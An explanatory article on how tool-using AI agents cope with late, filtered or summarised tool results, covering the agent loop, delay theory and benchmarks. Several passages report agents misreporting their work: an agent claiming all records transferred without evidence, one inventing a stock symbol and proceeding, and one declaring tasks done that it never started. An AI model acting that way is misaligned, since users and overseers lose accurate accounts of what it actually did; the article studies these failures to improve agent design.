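# Learning from delayed, filtered or summarised feedback in tool-using AI agents

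## How an agent finds out what its actions did

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. It acts through tools, which are ordinary programs that do things like query a database, edit files or browse the web. People use agents to repair software, analyse data and answer customers. An agent's only information about its surroundings is what its tools return. If that information is late, incomplete or summarised, the agent has to choose its next action without fully knowing what its last one did. Research on delayed, filtered and summarised feedback examines how agents behave in these conditions, what mistakes they make and which changes to the feedback help.

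### The agent loop

An agent has two parts. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues write them as an equation: an agentic language model is a language model plus a harness. The harness is the software around the model (some papers call it a scaffold). It assembles the text that the model reads, runs the tools, and stores whatever has to persist from one step to the next. The developer documentation for the Claude models, Anthropic's *How tool use works*, sets out the cycle that joins the two parts:

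1. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a description and a format for its inputs.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies the inputs.
3. The harness runs the program and collects the output.
4. The harness adds the call and its output, the tool result, to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
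5. The cycle repeats from step 2 until the model replies without a tool call.

Anthropic writes that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model receives a tool's description and the result of each call, but never the code that runs in between. If a tool that copies 5,000 records and a tool that copies none have the same description and return the same text, the model can't distinguish them.

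The loop works well in an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, where an agent has to fix failing tests in a program. The agent runs the tests and sees three failures. It reads the two relevant files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and sees all three pass. Then it writes its answer and the loop ends. The feedback is immediate and complete, and it measures what the user cares about. Many real tasks lack at least one of these properties.

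The model keeps nothing between steps. Van Duijn and colleagues describe it as a function without memory, so any information newer than its training has to come in through the input. The harness therefore resends the history at each step, and that history has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text the model can read at once.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) explains that a tool failure also reaches the model only as text in its history. Nothing interrupts the model or forces it to deal with the problem. It processes an error message like any other text, and if no error message arrives, it has no indication that the tool failed.

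### An export that stops part-way

An invented example shows what can go wrong. A user asks an agent to copy 5,000 customer records from an old database into a new billing system, then delete the old copies once all the records have been transferred. The agent calls an export tool.

| Time | What happened | What entered the agent's context | What the agent can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The export service accepted the job and began to copy | "Job 7731: working" | The service accepted the request |
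| 10:06 | The service copied record 3,100, met a malformed record, stopped, and wrote the error to its own log | Nothing | No more than at 10:00, since a running job and a dead one look alike |
| 10:20 | The agent asked for the job's status. The service returned the word "completed", an error flag and a count of 3,100. The harness passed on only the word | "Job 7731: completed" | The job is no longer running |
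| 11:45 | The harness ran short of context and replaced the morning's history with a summary | "Export run" | An export took place, with no job number and no count |

The reply at 10:00 is a receipt, which shows that the service accepted the job but not that the job succeeded. Such receipts are common. *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) includes a real one, where a request for a report immediately returns an identifier, the status "working" and a suggested interval of one second between status checks. Web servers have long used a similar reply, *202 Accepted*, which the HTTP standard describes as "intentionally noncommittal" because the server may still refuse the request when it processes it.

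The status at 10:20 is realistic. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to tools. Vaswani notes that under its July 2026 specification, a job counts as "completed" even if its tool returned an error. The status "failed" is for errors in the protocol's own messages. The tool's error flag sits in the result, next to the status, so a harness can forward both. Forwarding only the status turns a loud failure, which the tool reports as an error, into a silent failure, which looks like a normal result.

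By 11:45 the agent has reached the deletion. "Export run" is true whether 5,000 records were copied, 3,100 or none. If the agent deletes the old copies now, 1,900 customers will disappear from both systems, and nothing in its context indicates that it shouldn't. It could instead query the billing system and count the rows. An agent can seek feedback that nobody sent it, but it needs some reason to look. Likewise, if the user asks whether all the records went across and the agent replies "yes", that answer is fabricated, because the evidence does not support it. An honest failure would be to reply that it cannot confirm the number.

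### Four changes to feedback, and why designers accept them

The export suffered from four separate changes to its feedback. Each has a respectable reason behind it.

Feedback is delayed, in the sense used here, when the agent has to make further decisions before it receives the result. A long wait alone does not make feedback delayed. If the harness had simply waited until 10:06 for the export to end, the model would have made no choices in the meantime, and the result would have been the next thing it read. Designers often cannot make the harness wait like this. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* documentation notes that many programs along the route cut a connection that stays open for more than a few seconds, and that a job with an identifier survives a crash that would end an open connection. Waiting also wastes time that the agent could spend on something else, and the benchmark *AsyncTool*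 (2026) tests whether agents can use that time. Designers face the same choice when an agent hands part of its task to a subagent, a further agent that reports back to it. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) defines one delegation tool that waits for the subagent's final response, and another that returns an identifier immediately and delivers the outcome later.

Late results create further problems because both the world and the agent's plans have changed in the meantime. *Async-RBench* (2026) includes cases in which a late result corrects provisional information that the agent has already relied on, and others in which an old result arrives after a newer state has taken effect. Results can also conflict or arrive twice. Woo and colleagues observe that a timeout alone does not show that an operation failed to take effect. If the export request had timed out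 at 10:00, a second request might have copied every customer twice, unless the export was idempotent, meaning that running it several times has the same effect as running it once. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server acknowledges a request to cancel but may finish the job anyway.

The status reply was filtered, meaning that parts of the result were removed. A fault can cause this, such as a connection that drops halfway through a reply, but more often the designer does it on purpose to save context and money. Tool results accumulate in the history, and the harness resends them at every later step. Anthropic warns that a single large file or a command with long output can add thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which models read text). A report on each of 5,000 records would crowd out much else, so cutting it is sensible. But whoever writes the filter has to guess in advance which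 fields will matter, and in the export the guess was wrong.

When a tool logs an error message but doesn't return it, the agent's feedback has been filtered, but the full message still exists, and an agent with permission to read the log could recover it. The usual reason for this arrangement is security. MITRE's *CWE-209*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers error messages that reveal sensitive information. For example, a failed attack on a database may produce a message that exposes the structure of the query, which helps the attacker improve the next attempt. MITRE advises developers to limit messages to the details that are useful to the intended audience, and to record any other necessary detail in logs. This is sound advice for a public website, where the reader may be hostile. Applied without thought to an agent's tools, it withholds the cause of a failure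 from the agent trying to fix it. The advice doesn't require this, because an agent with a legitimate task can be the intended audience.

Summarised feedback is a shorter text or a statistic that stands in for the original results. Unlike a filter, which passes on parts of the original, a summary is new text, so it can be wrong as well as incomplete. The summary's words "export run", for example, appear nowhere in what the service returned. Designers accept this risk because long tasks overflow the context window. Replacing an agent's history with a summary is called compaction, and Anthropic cautions that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost in the process. Subagents also produce summaries. In Anthropic's system, only a subagent's final response goes back to the main agent, adding about a paragraph to its context where the full record might run to many pages. If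 the subagent leaves out a malformed record, the main agent cannot detect the omission from that paragraph alone.

Some of these losses are also easier for the agent to repair than others. Until 11:45, the agent had the job number and could have used it to query the service again or search the log. The summary left out the number, so the agent lost the easiest way to find out what had happened.

### Three meanings of "learning"

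Writers on agents use the word "learning" for three processes, which run on different timescales and go wrong in different ways.

An agent may correct its course within a run. If the harness had passed on the count at 10:20, the agent could have read "3,100", repaired the malformed record and restarted the export from there. Van Duijn and colleagues describe this pattern as observing, reflecting and retrying: the harness gives the model the error message, and the model tries other inputs or another tool, or tells the user. This does not change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. The correction depends on the text in the model's context, so it is lost once that text is gone.

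A harness can also save records of earlier runs and include them in the model's context in later ones. After problems with the export service, a useful note would be that "completed" does not mean all the records arrived, and that the agent should count the rows. The weights again stay fixed, but lessons carry over to later runs, including mistaken ones. If the saved record is only the words "export run", a later agent may take it as evidence that the service is reliable.

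Training changes the agent's weights. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets the agent attempt many tasks, scores each attempt with a number called a reward, and adjusts the weights so that the actions behind high scores become more likely. This raises the problem of credit assignment, or working out which earlier action caused a later outcome. The source of the score also matters. If the developer computes the reward from the status word "completed", an agent that copies only 3,100 of 5,000 records scores as well as one that copies them all, so training does not encourage the agent to check whether any are missing.

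Results about one of these processes do not automatically apply to the others. An agent that recovers well from an error message within a run may still keep useless notes. Similarly, a delay that makes training slow and unstable may be harmless to a trained model that only has to wait.

### What each kind of study can show

The evidence comes from six kinds of study, and the export helps to show how far each of them reaches.

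A theorem can quantify how much performance even the best possible learner must lose to a given delay, under stated assumptions about the learner and its environment. It does not establish whether a language model in a harness satisfies those assumptions.

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *AsyncTool*, for example, simulates slow tools and tests whether a model keeps track of several pending jobs. A benchmark gives success rates for particular models under particular conditions, but usually reveals little about why a model failed. Small differences in scores may also be due to chance. Woo and colleagues cite measurements on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software repair tasks, in which single-run scores varied by between 2.2 and 6.0 points.

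In fault injection, experimenters break the tools on purpose. They might stop the export at record 3,100, with an error message in some runs and without one in others. Because they know what failed, they can check whether the agent noticed, which is very hard to do in ordinary use. But they also choose how often the tools fail, so their results can't be used to estimate how common such failures are outside the experiment.

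A controlled comparison keeps the failure the same and varies the feedback. Woo and colleagues show a model the same failure in different forms, for example with the error left inside the tool result or restated in a new message. They run the models on software that produces identical output from identical input, so any difference in the next action must come from the form of the feedback. This is the strongest design for establishing causes, but it establishes them only within the range of models tested. Those were 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, none of them among the strongest systems of late 2026, and a stronger model may not share their weaknesses.

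Trace studies examine agents in actual use. An execution trace is the full record of a run, including the model's messages, the tool calls and the tool results. A large collection of traces shows which errors occur in practice and in what proportions. Researchers cannot repeat a past run with better feedback, so they can only infer causes. Some failures also leave no sign in the trace. The export's trace contains the word "completed" and no error, so a researcher who had only the trace might well count that run as a success.

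Incident reports each cover a single failure in depth, often with server logs that a trace lacks, so they can reveal silent failures that trace studies miss. They can show that a type of failure happens but not how often, because organisations write reports about failures that they discovered and thought worth explaining. If an export lost 1,900 customers and nobody noticed, there would be no report.

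## Theory: what delay and lost detail cost a learner

Researchers studied late and partial feedback long before anyone built an agent out of a language model. When Walsh, Nouri and colleagues published *Planning and Learning in Environments with Delayed Feedback* in 2007, the field already had more than thirty years of results. In theory, the harm from a delay depends heavily on what is delayed. If an agent must act before it knows the current state of the world, its planning problem can grow exponentially with the delay. But an agent that sees the current state and only learns late how well its past choices worked loses little, as long as the world stays the same in the meantime.

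### Acting without seeing the state

The usual starting point is the Markov decision process, a model in which the world is always in one of a set of states. The agent picks an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent always knows the current state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent may not know the state. It gets only an observation whose probability depends on the state, and several states may produce the same observation.

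Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the example of a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. To act well, the robot has to keep a belief state, which is a probability for every state of the world given everything the robot has done and observed. In symbols, the model consists of:

- S, the set of states, and A, the set of actions
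- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a), the expected reward for action a in state s
- Ω, the set of possible observations, and O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′

If b(s) is the agent's probability for state s, then after action a and observation o its new probability for s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

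The sum gives the probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by O gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row, running west to east. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and an agent that hits the end of the row stays where it is. The agent starts with a belief of one third on each non-goal square, moves east, and doesn't see the goal. Its belief is now 0.10 for the first square and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. After it moves east again and still doesn't see the goal, its belief for the fourth square rises to 0.736. The agent has made the same observation twice but learned a good deal about where it is,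 because it knows which moves it tried and that it would have seen the goal had it been on the third square.

The formula also shows how the harness's filtering affected the agent's belief about the customer export. Suppose that, before asking for the status, the agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to the service having copied everything and 0.1 to it having stopped part-way. The harness returns "completed" in either state, so O equals 1 for both and the probabilities don't change. A count of 3,100 is impossible if the service copied everything, so seeing that count would have raised the probability that it stopped part-way to 1. Filtering makes O equal for states that the full result would have distinguished.

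In this model, actions that change the world and actions that gather information both matter only through the reward they lead to. If the agent assigns a probability of 0.1 to the copy being partial, deleting the old records immediately loses 190 customers on average (0.1 × 1,900), which is a large loss to accept for skipping one query.

### Old observations and pending actions

Delay is a form of partial observability. If every observation arrives k steps late, the agent knows the state of k steps ago and the k actions it has taken since. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that together these form the augmented state, which contains all the information the agent can have at that moment. The agent can therefore treat the augmented state as an ordinary state, which turns the delayed problem back into a Markov decision process.

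The new process is much larger, with |S| × |A|ᵏ states instead of |S|. With 10 states and 4 actions, a delay of 3 steps gives 640 states, a delay of 5 gives 10,240, and a delay of 10 gives more than ten million. Walsh and colleagues prove that for some problems no smaller equivalent exists. They also prove that planning under constant delay is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as problems grow. In their experiments, the methods that planned over augmented states became infeasible beyond a delay of 5.

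The explosion in the number of states affects planning more than data collection because, as Walsh and colleagues note, an agent can learn how single steps work from a manageable number of trials and compute the rest. Having a huge number of states also doesn't always require a complicated rule for choosing actions. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* considers actions that take effect several steps after the agent chooses them, and proves that rules based on the original states are sufficient if the rules may change from one step to the next.

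Constant delay is easier to handle than random delay, which can deliver observations out of order. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025), the agent receives the third state at time 4 and the second only at time 5. It sets the third state aside until the second arrives, which keeps the bookkeeping simple but leaves the newest information unused for a step. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) adds a count of the steps since the last observation to the augmented state. The timing of rewards also matters, because a reward that arrived before its state would be a clue to that state. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) therefore assumes that rewards arrive together with the late states.

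A stock-ordering problem shows why the pending actions belong in the bundle. A shop needs ten units of something, has none, and waits three days for each delivery. One buyer orders whatever is missing from the shelf, while another also counts the units already on order.

| Day | Shelf-only buyer: on shelf | Orders | Counting buyer: on shelf | Already on order | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
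| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The shelf-only buyer ends 20 units over, though each order made sense given what was on the shelf and would have worked with instant delivery. Walsh and colleagues call this strategy memoryless, and report that it can work tolerably when the delay is short relative to how fast conditions change. Another of their strategies is to wait for each result before acting again. A buyer who does this also ends with exactly ten units, but reacts slowly. If the shop's need rises to fourteen on day 1, the counting buyer orders four more at once and has them on day 4, while the waiting buyer orders on day 3 and has them on day 6.

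The counting buyer roughly follows Walsh and colleagues' algorithm, Model Based Simulation. The algorithm starts from the last observed state, predicts the most likely effect of each pending action, and acts as if the predicted state were the real one. When the outcome of every action is certain, this gives the best possible policy without the exponential computation. When each step may depart from its most likely outcome with probability up to δ, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most γδRₘₐₓ/(1−γ)², where Rₘₐₓ is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor for future rewards. With γ = 0.9, a 1% chance of a less likely outcome allows an error of up to 9% of the largest possible discounted total, and a 10% chance allows up to 90%, which makes the guarantee too loose to be much use.

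A supplier may accept an order and never ship it. A buyer who counts pending orders as incoming stock will then wait for goods that aren't coming, because they treated the acceptance as proof of delivery. A language-model agent usually has its pending calls in its context, so it could count them in the same way, at least until compaction removes them. Business simulations give such agents longer problems of this kind.

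### The price of late lessons

Suppose now that the agent can see its situation well enough and lacks only the results of its earlier choices. The simplest model of this is the bandit problem, in which the agent chooses one of several options each round and learns only that option's reward. An agent that has to pick one of two search tools for each query faces this problem.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, measure the cost of delay by regret, which is the total reward of the best single choice in hindsight minus the total that the agent actually collected:

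Rₙ = maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(a) − Σₜ rₜ(aₜ)

Here rₜ(a) is the reward that option a would have given in round t, aₜ is the option the agent chose in that round, and the sums run over n rounds. If one tool works 90% of the time and the other 70%, each call to the weaker one adds 0.2 to the expected regret, so 50 such calls produce ten fewer successes on average.

In the stochastic case, each option's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Joulani and colleagues prove that delay then has an additive cost:

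expected regret with delay ≤ expected regret without delay + Σᵢ Δᵢ E[Gᵢ]

Δᵢ is the gap between option i and the best option, and Gᵢ is the largest number of results from option i that the agent is waiting for at any one time. With the two search tools and never more than 20 results outstanding, delay adds at most 0.2 × 20 = 4 lost successes, however many calls the agent makes. UCB1 is a standard algorithm that favours options with a good average or few trials so far. Over 10,000 calls, Joulani and colleagues' bound for its delayed version allows about 369 lost successes even without delay, plus those 4 from delay.

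The proof shows why delay does so little harm. The algorithm stores incoming results in a separate queue for each option and feeds them to a learner built for immediate feedback. When that learner tries option B, it can use the result of any call to B, because all of B's results come from the same distribution. The algorithm has to wait only when B's queue is empty, and it then keeps choosing B until a result arrives.

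The adversarial case drops the fixed distributions. The rewards may follow any sequence at all, so yesterday's results may be no guide to today's. Joulani and colleagues handle this by running several copies of a no-delay learner. Each copy sits out until the result of its last choice arrives. If f(n) bounds the regret without delay and G is the expected value of the largest number of outstanding results, then

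expected regret with delay ≤ (G + 1) × f(n / (G + 1))

f(n) typically grows with the square root of n, so the bound is √(G + 1) times the original. A constant delay of 3 doubles the bound, and a delay of 20 multiplies it by about 4.6. This penalty grows with the length of the run, unlike the four lost successes above.

Joulani and colleagues could not prove that delay must multiply regret in adversarial bandit problems, and later work showed that their 2013 bound is too pessimistic. Their copies learn separately, which wastes data. In *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016) instead use one learner that updates whenever a result comes in, and limit how far its choice probabilities can drift during the delay. They show that with K options, T rounds and a constant delay of d, the best achievable worst-case regret is of order √((K + d)T),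 up to logarithmic factors. The delay is added to K here, rather than multiplying it as in the copies' guarantee of √((d + 1)KT). For 4 options and a delay of 20, the unavoidable increase in regret is therefore a factor of about 2.4, not 4.6.

In practice, delays are rarely this uniform, and a few results may never arrive. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2022) proves a lower bound for this case, and an earlier algorithm attains it. Under this bound, a learner can ignore any set of rounds and lose at most one unit of reward for each, so that only delays in the remaining rounds add to its loss. A tool call that never returns therefore causes only a small loss if the learner stops waiting for it.

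Similar results hold for full decision processes when the delay falls between runs. In *Posterior Sampling with Delayed Feedback for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Kuang, Yin and colleagues (2023) find that random delays add a term to the regret that is proportional to the expected delay and doesn't grow with the number of runs. For adversarial rewards, Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* that the extra regret grows no faster than the square root of the total delay. Lancewicki and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that no algorithm can improve on that rate. The exponential growth from the previous section doesn't appear in either model because the agent sees the current state throughout each run, and only the record it learns from arrives later.

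Kulkarni and colleagues even add delay on purpose. Their algorithm evaluates each policy with runs made after that policy was in use, and it keeps updating in the meantime. The wait hurts performance no more than the estimation errors that are there anyway. Nobody has proved this for language models, but it suggests that a developer training an agent would probably do better to reward a row count an hour later than the word "completed" at once. All these bounds assume that the late result is correct.

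### When a count is enough

A sufficient statistic is a summary that loses nothing relevant to the question. If θ is the unknown quantity and X is the full record, a summary Z computed from X is sufficient for θ when Pr(θ | X) = Pr(θ | Z) for any prior probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a correctly computed belief state has this property, so the rest of the history adds no information about the current state of the world. The counting buyer's total is a simpler case. Stock plus pending orders determines how many units to order, so the order dates don't matter.

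Success counts are the summary an agent is most likely to keep about its tools. Suppose tool A has succeeded in 7 of 10 calls and tool B in 6 of 10. If A's calls are independent and each has the same chance p of success, any particular sequence of ten calls with seven successes has probability p⁷(1−p)³, so the order carries no information about p. The agent can discard the logs, keep the two counts, and prefer A.

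Now suppose that A's maker released a new version after the seventh call, and that the old version succeeded all seven times while the new one failed all three. A simple rule for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record. The rule puts the chance of success on the next call at 67% for A and 58% for B when applied to the total counts. It gives A only 20% when applied to the new version alone. "Seven out of ten" is accurate whether or not the version changed, but here it leads the agent to choose the wrong tool. The full record would at least have given the agent reason to suspect a change. If A were stable, all 120 possible arrangements of the three failures would be equally likely, and only one puts them all at the end.

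Whether a summary is sufficient here depends on the assumption that the order of results doesn't matter. The queues used by Joulani and colleagues rely on the same assumption, which is why delay does little harm in their setting. A version change invalidates both the queue and the count, because a late result from the old version is no longer a fair sample of the tool the agent is about to call.

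A summary can also merge the results of different tools, which makes credit assignment harder. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner that sees only the sum of the rewards that arrive in each round, without knowing which choices earned them. If the learner knows the expected delay or a limit on it, the delay still only adds to the reward it loses, rather than multiplying the loss. This result again requires stable options, because the learner interprets the sums by staying with one option long enough for most of the arriving rewards to come from it, which doesn't work if the option changes in the meantime.

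The data-processing inequality gives the general limit. It uses mutual information, written I, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another on average. If someone computes Z from X alone, then

I(θ; Z) ≤ I(θ; X)

and the two sides are equal exactly when Z is sufficient for θ. In the export, a belief of 0.9 and 0.1 has an uncertainty of 0.47 bits. The count removes all of it and the word "completed" removes none. Asking another model to expand "completed" into a well-written paragraph doesn't change that. The inequality applies only when the summariser works from X alone, though. A subagent that queries the billing system while writing its summary has a new source, and can add information that the old result lacked.

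### Where language-model agents break the assumptions

The guarantees above apply to particular algorithms, and a language model in a harness runs none of them. Nothing in the agent loop computes b′(s′). The model reads its history and produces text, which may include "the export probably finished" without a probability attached or a consistent rule for revising it. Kaelbling and colleagues' claim that a belief can replace the history holds only for a correctly computed belief. Researchers have used bandit problems to test how close language models come to good choices without these algorithms. The models may do better than the worst-case bounds suggest, because those bounds describe learners that start with no information about which option is good, and a language model's training text has often covered the tools.

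The theory also needs a complete list of possible states, and Kaelbling and colleagues assume the agent has one, as part of a complete and correct model of the world. In their formula, if the agent considers a state impossible and thinks no action could lead to it, the state's probability stays at zero whatever the agent observes. An agent that allows only for "running" and "finished" will never conclude "stopped at a malformed record", even if it updates perfectly. No complete list exists for the possible causes of a software failure. A language model has an advantage here over the textbook learner, because it can propose a cause that no designer wrote down. But it cannot assign sound probabilities to causes that nobody has thought of, so it cannot be sure that a summary has kept what matters.

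A language model may make a better decision from a short extract than from the full text, because it can overlook or misread something in its context. An ideal learner would lose nothing by receiving everything, since it can always ignore extra information. But a language model might miss a malformed record in a 5,000-line log and notice it in a three-line extract. The data-processing inequality implies that the log contains at least as much information as the extract, but not that the model will get as much out of it.

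## Benchmarks in which tool results arrive late

The theorems about delay apply to algorithms that language models don't run, so researchers have had to measure how delay affects language-model agents. In their benchmarks, agents usually do worse when results arrive late. It is harder to tell how much of the difference is due to the delay, because the main comparisons often change other things too.

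### A kitchen with timers

*Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025) is an early test in which language models direct a robot cook in a game, one action at a time. Some actions, such as putting cheese on a bun, take effect at once. Others start a timer, so a patty put on the stove is cooked only several steps later, and a good cook cuts the lettuce in the meantime. The best performer was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, using ReAct, a method in which the model writes out some reasoning, picks one action and reads the new state of the kitchen before continuing. It succeeded in 47% of runs on the synchronous tasks, which involve no timers, and in 11% on the asynchronous ones.

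The synchronous and asynchronous sets differ in more than timers. The synchronous recipes are all sandwiches and burgers made with ready-cooked ingredients, and the only special station they need is a cutting board. The asynchronous set adds fried food and soup, which need stoves, fryers and sinks. Its shortest solutions take 19 to 82 steps, compared with 10 to 63 in the synchronous set. Each station can work on only one item at a time, and breaking that rule accounted for 53.4% of asynchronous failures and 24.5% of synchronous ones. Having more stations creates more chances to break the rule, with or without timers.

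Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison by setting the cooking time to zero in three of the asynchronous tasks. GPT-4o's success rates on these tasks rose from 20%, 30% and 40% to 50%, 60% and 50%. With ten runs per task, that is an increase from 9 successes out of 30 to 16. Delay probably makes these tasks harder, but a difference of seven runs could also be due to chance.

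In *Robotouille*, the effects of the agent's actions take time, but the feedback is never late because the agent gets a current description of the kitchen after every action. Even so, the agent sometimes treated a job it had started as finished. Given a fuller account of the rules, GPT-4o still failed 18 times on those three tasks, and 7 of those failures came from misreading the description, typically by assuming that meat on a stove was already cooked. This resembles taking a receipt as proof of success, except that here the model had the correct information.

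### Tool calls that return a placeholder

*AsyncTool*, published in May 2026, delays the tool results. It gives a model two or three unrelated tasks at once. One task might be to find Alpha Tech's stock symbol, check the price and buy 20 shares, while another is to create a folder. The model makes one tool call per turn. It first gets a message that the function is still being executed, and the real result arrives on a later turn, labelled with its task and call. A good agent works on another task while it waits.

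The benchmark has 712 problems, 252 with two tasks and 460 with three. A problem counts as solved only if the agent makes the right calls for every task and leaves the right final state. Of the 19 models tested, the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 did best, solving 38.06% of the problems. GPT-5 solved 31.32%.

These scores understate how often individual tasks succeed, because one failed task fails the whole problem. GPT-4.1 completed 67% of individual tasks. If its successes were independent, it would solve 0.67² = 45% of the two-task problems and 0.67³ = 30% of the three-task ones, or about 35% overall. It did slightly better, with about 49% and 32%. The scoring rule therefore accounts for the fall from 67% to 38%, and any harm from delay must already be reflected in the 67%.

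To isolate the effect of the delay, *AsyncTool* repeats runs with results arriving after different numbers of turns. The table shows, for some of the models, the percentage of problems each one solved.

| Model | 0 or 1 turns, at random | 1 or 2 turns, at random | Always 2 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34.55 | 29.49 | 26.40 |
| GPT-4o | 35.53 | 28.79 | 26.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.25 | 29.35 | 25.70 |
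| Qwen-Max | 34.41 | 30.20 | 30.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 26.26 | 16.57 | 14.61 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.08 | 11.24 | 10.96 |

Because the tasks stay the same, this is much better evidence than the headline score. GPT-4.1 loses about a quarter of its successes between the shortest and longest delays, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus loses 44%. However, GPT-4.1 scored 38.06% in the main run, higher than all three of its scores in the table, while Qwen-Max scored 25.56%, lower than all three of its own. Differences of a few points between runs are therefore weak evidence.

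None of these conditions removes the delay entirely, but *AsyncTool* also gives scores with immediate results for four older open models. With the two-task and three-task figures combined, delay more than halved the success rates of three of them. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 13.1% of problems solved with immediate results to 6.0% with delayed ones, GLM-4-9B from 15.9% to 6.9%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 12.9% to 5.3%. Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest of the four, fell only from 39.7% to 31.0%, so better models may well lose less to delay.

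The most revealing failure is continuing a task before a needed result has come back. In one run, the agent asked for Alpha Tech's stock symbol, received the placeholder, and on the next turn requested the price of "ATGL", a symbol it had made up. The real symbol was "ALPH", and the next step in the task was to buy shares. Weaker models did this more often, while stronger ones tended to treat the second call as dependent on the first and work on something else.

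Agents also lost track of tasks. In one example, an agent completed two tasks and reported that everything was done without having started the third. This kind of error was more common with three tasks than with two, and models of around 70 billion parameters almost never made it. Some agents called a tool that belonged to a different task, and they rarely recovered. Several small models scored badly even though they switched between tasks often.

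The benchmark does not test the important skill of checking whether the last action worked. Agents have to wait for results that they need as inputs, but they can get full marks without learning the outcome of their final step. In the benchmark's own example of a correct run, the agent announces that all tasks are complete while the share purchase has returned only the placeholder.

### Late reports from subagents

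*Async-RBench*, from October 2026, examines what agents do with late results. A main agent splits a task among subagents and keeps working while they run. Because subagents finish at unpredictable times, no two agents would face the same situation without some control over timing. A controller therefore holds each finished result until the run meets certain conditions, for example that the main agent has already received another result. It adds at most one new result to each call to the model, and by default allows up to four responses before it delivers the next. If the conditions are never met, it releases the result after a maximum wait. The agent isn't told whether the result is current or which parts of its work are affected.

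The benchmark has 200 tasks, 25 for each of eight scenarios. The last column of the table is the average response score of the nine agents tested, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Scenario | Example | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed authority | The details of an invoice arrive after the agent has checked its folder and summary table | 29.1 |
| Staleness and ordering | An old offer arrives after the agent has saved a newer agreement | 40.2 |
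| Conflicting results | New evidence arrives after the agent has ranked the causes of a slow database | 31.2 |
| Duplication and replay | A completion message arrives again after the agent has integrated the work | 8.6 |
| Partial to complete | Extracts from two spreadsheets arrive before the full merged table | 21.3 |
| Subagent failure | A subagent declines its share of a set of restaurant deliveries | 12.2 |
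| Scope and dependencies | A soundtrack for a whole slideshow arrives after the agent has planned to insert it on one slide | 57.5 |
| Resource stragglers | A key diagnosis is late while fewer subagents can run at once | 60.7 |

To compute the response score, the evaluator uses a list of requirements written for each late result, which the agent never sees. Four parts of the list concern the agent's conduct: changes it must make (C), valid work it must preserve (R), changes it must not make (F) and checks it must run (V). A fifth part describes the required outcome (O). Each part gets a score between 0 and 1. If P is the average over whichever of C, R, F and V apply, and Q is the score for the outcome, then

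response score = 100 × (P + Q) ÷ 2

In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra was writing a research proposal when a late result added requirements on speed and memory. It included the new requirements (C = 1) and kept the original goals (R = 1), but never properly checked the revised text (V = 0). F didn't apply, so P was 2/3. The finished proposal met the requirements, so Q was 1 and the score was 83.3. Scoring conduct (P) separately from outcome (Q) matters because an agent can reach a good outcome by bad means. An agent that makes a forbidden change and later undoes it can recover the outcome score but not the lost credit for conduct.

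The nine agents scored between 19.2 (Gemini 3 Flash High) and 45.1 (Claude Sonnet 5). Several of the models came out in mid-2026, but none was among the strongest systems of late 2026. To check that the requirements were achievable, the researchers wrote a reference program for each late result, starting from the situations that three of the agents had reached. These programs, written with knowledge of the requirements, scored 96 to 99. The same three agents scored 19.2 to 39.7 when they saw the late results and 3.7 to 16.1 when they continued without seeing them, so they made some use of the results.

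The scenario averages are hard to interpret because an agent that ends its run before the late result arrives scores zero. This may explain part of the very low score for duplicates. A duplicate contains no new information, so an agent that has finished its work has little reason to wait for it. The average was 40.2 for old offers and other stale results, where the agent should also leave valid work alone. The researchers warn that the scenarios draw on different tasks and that the gaps between them don't show which skill is hardest.

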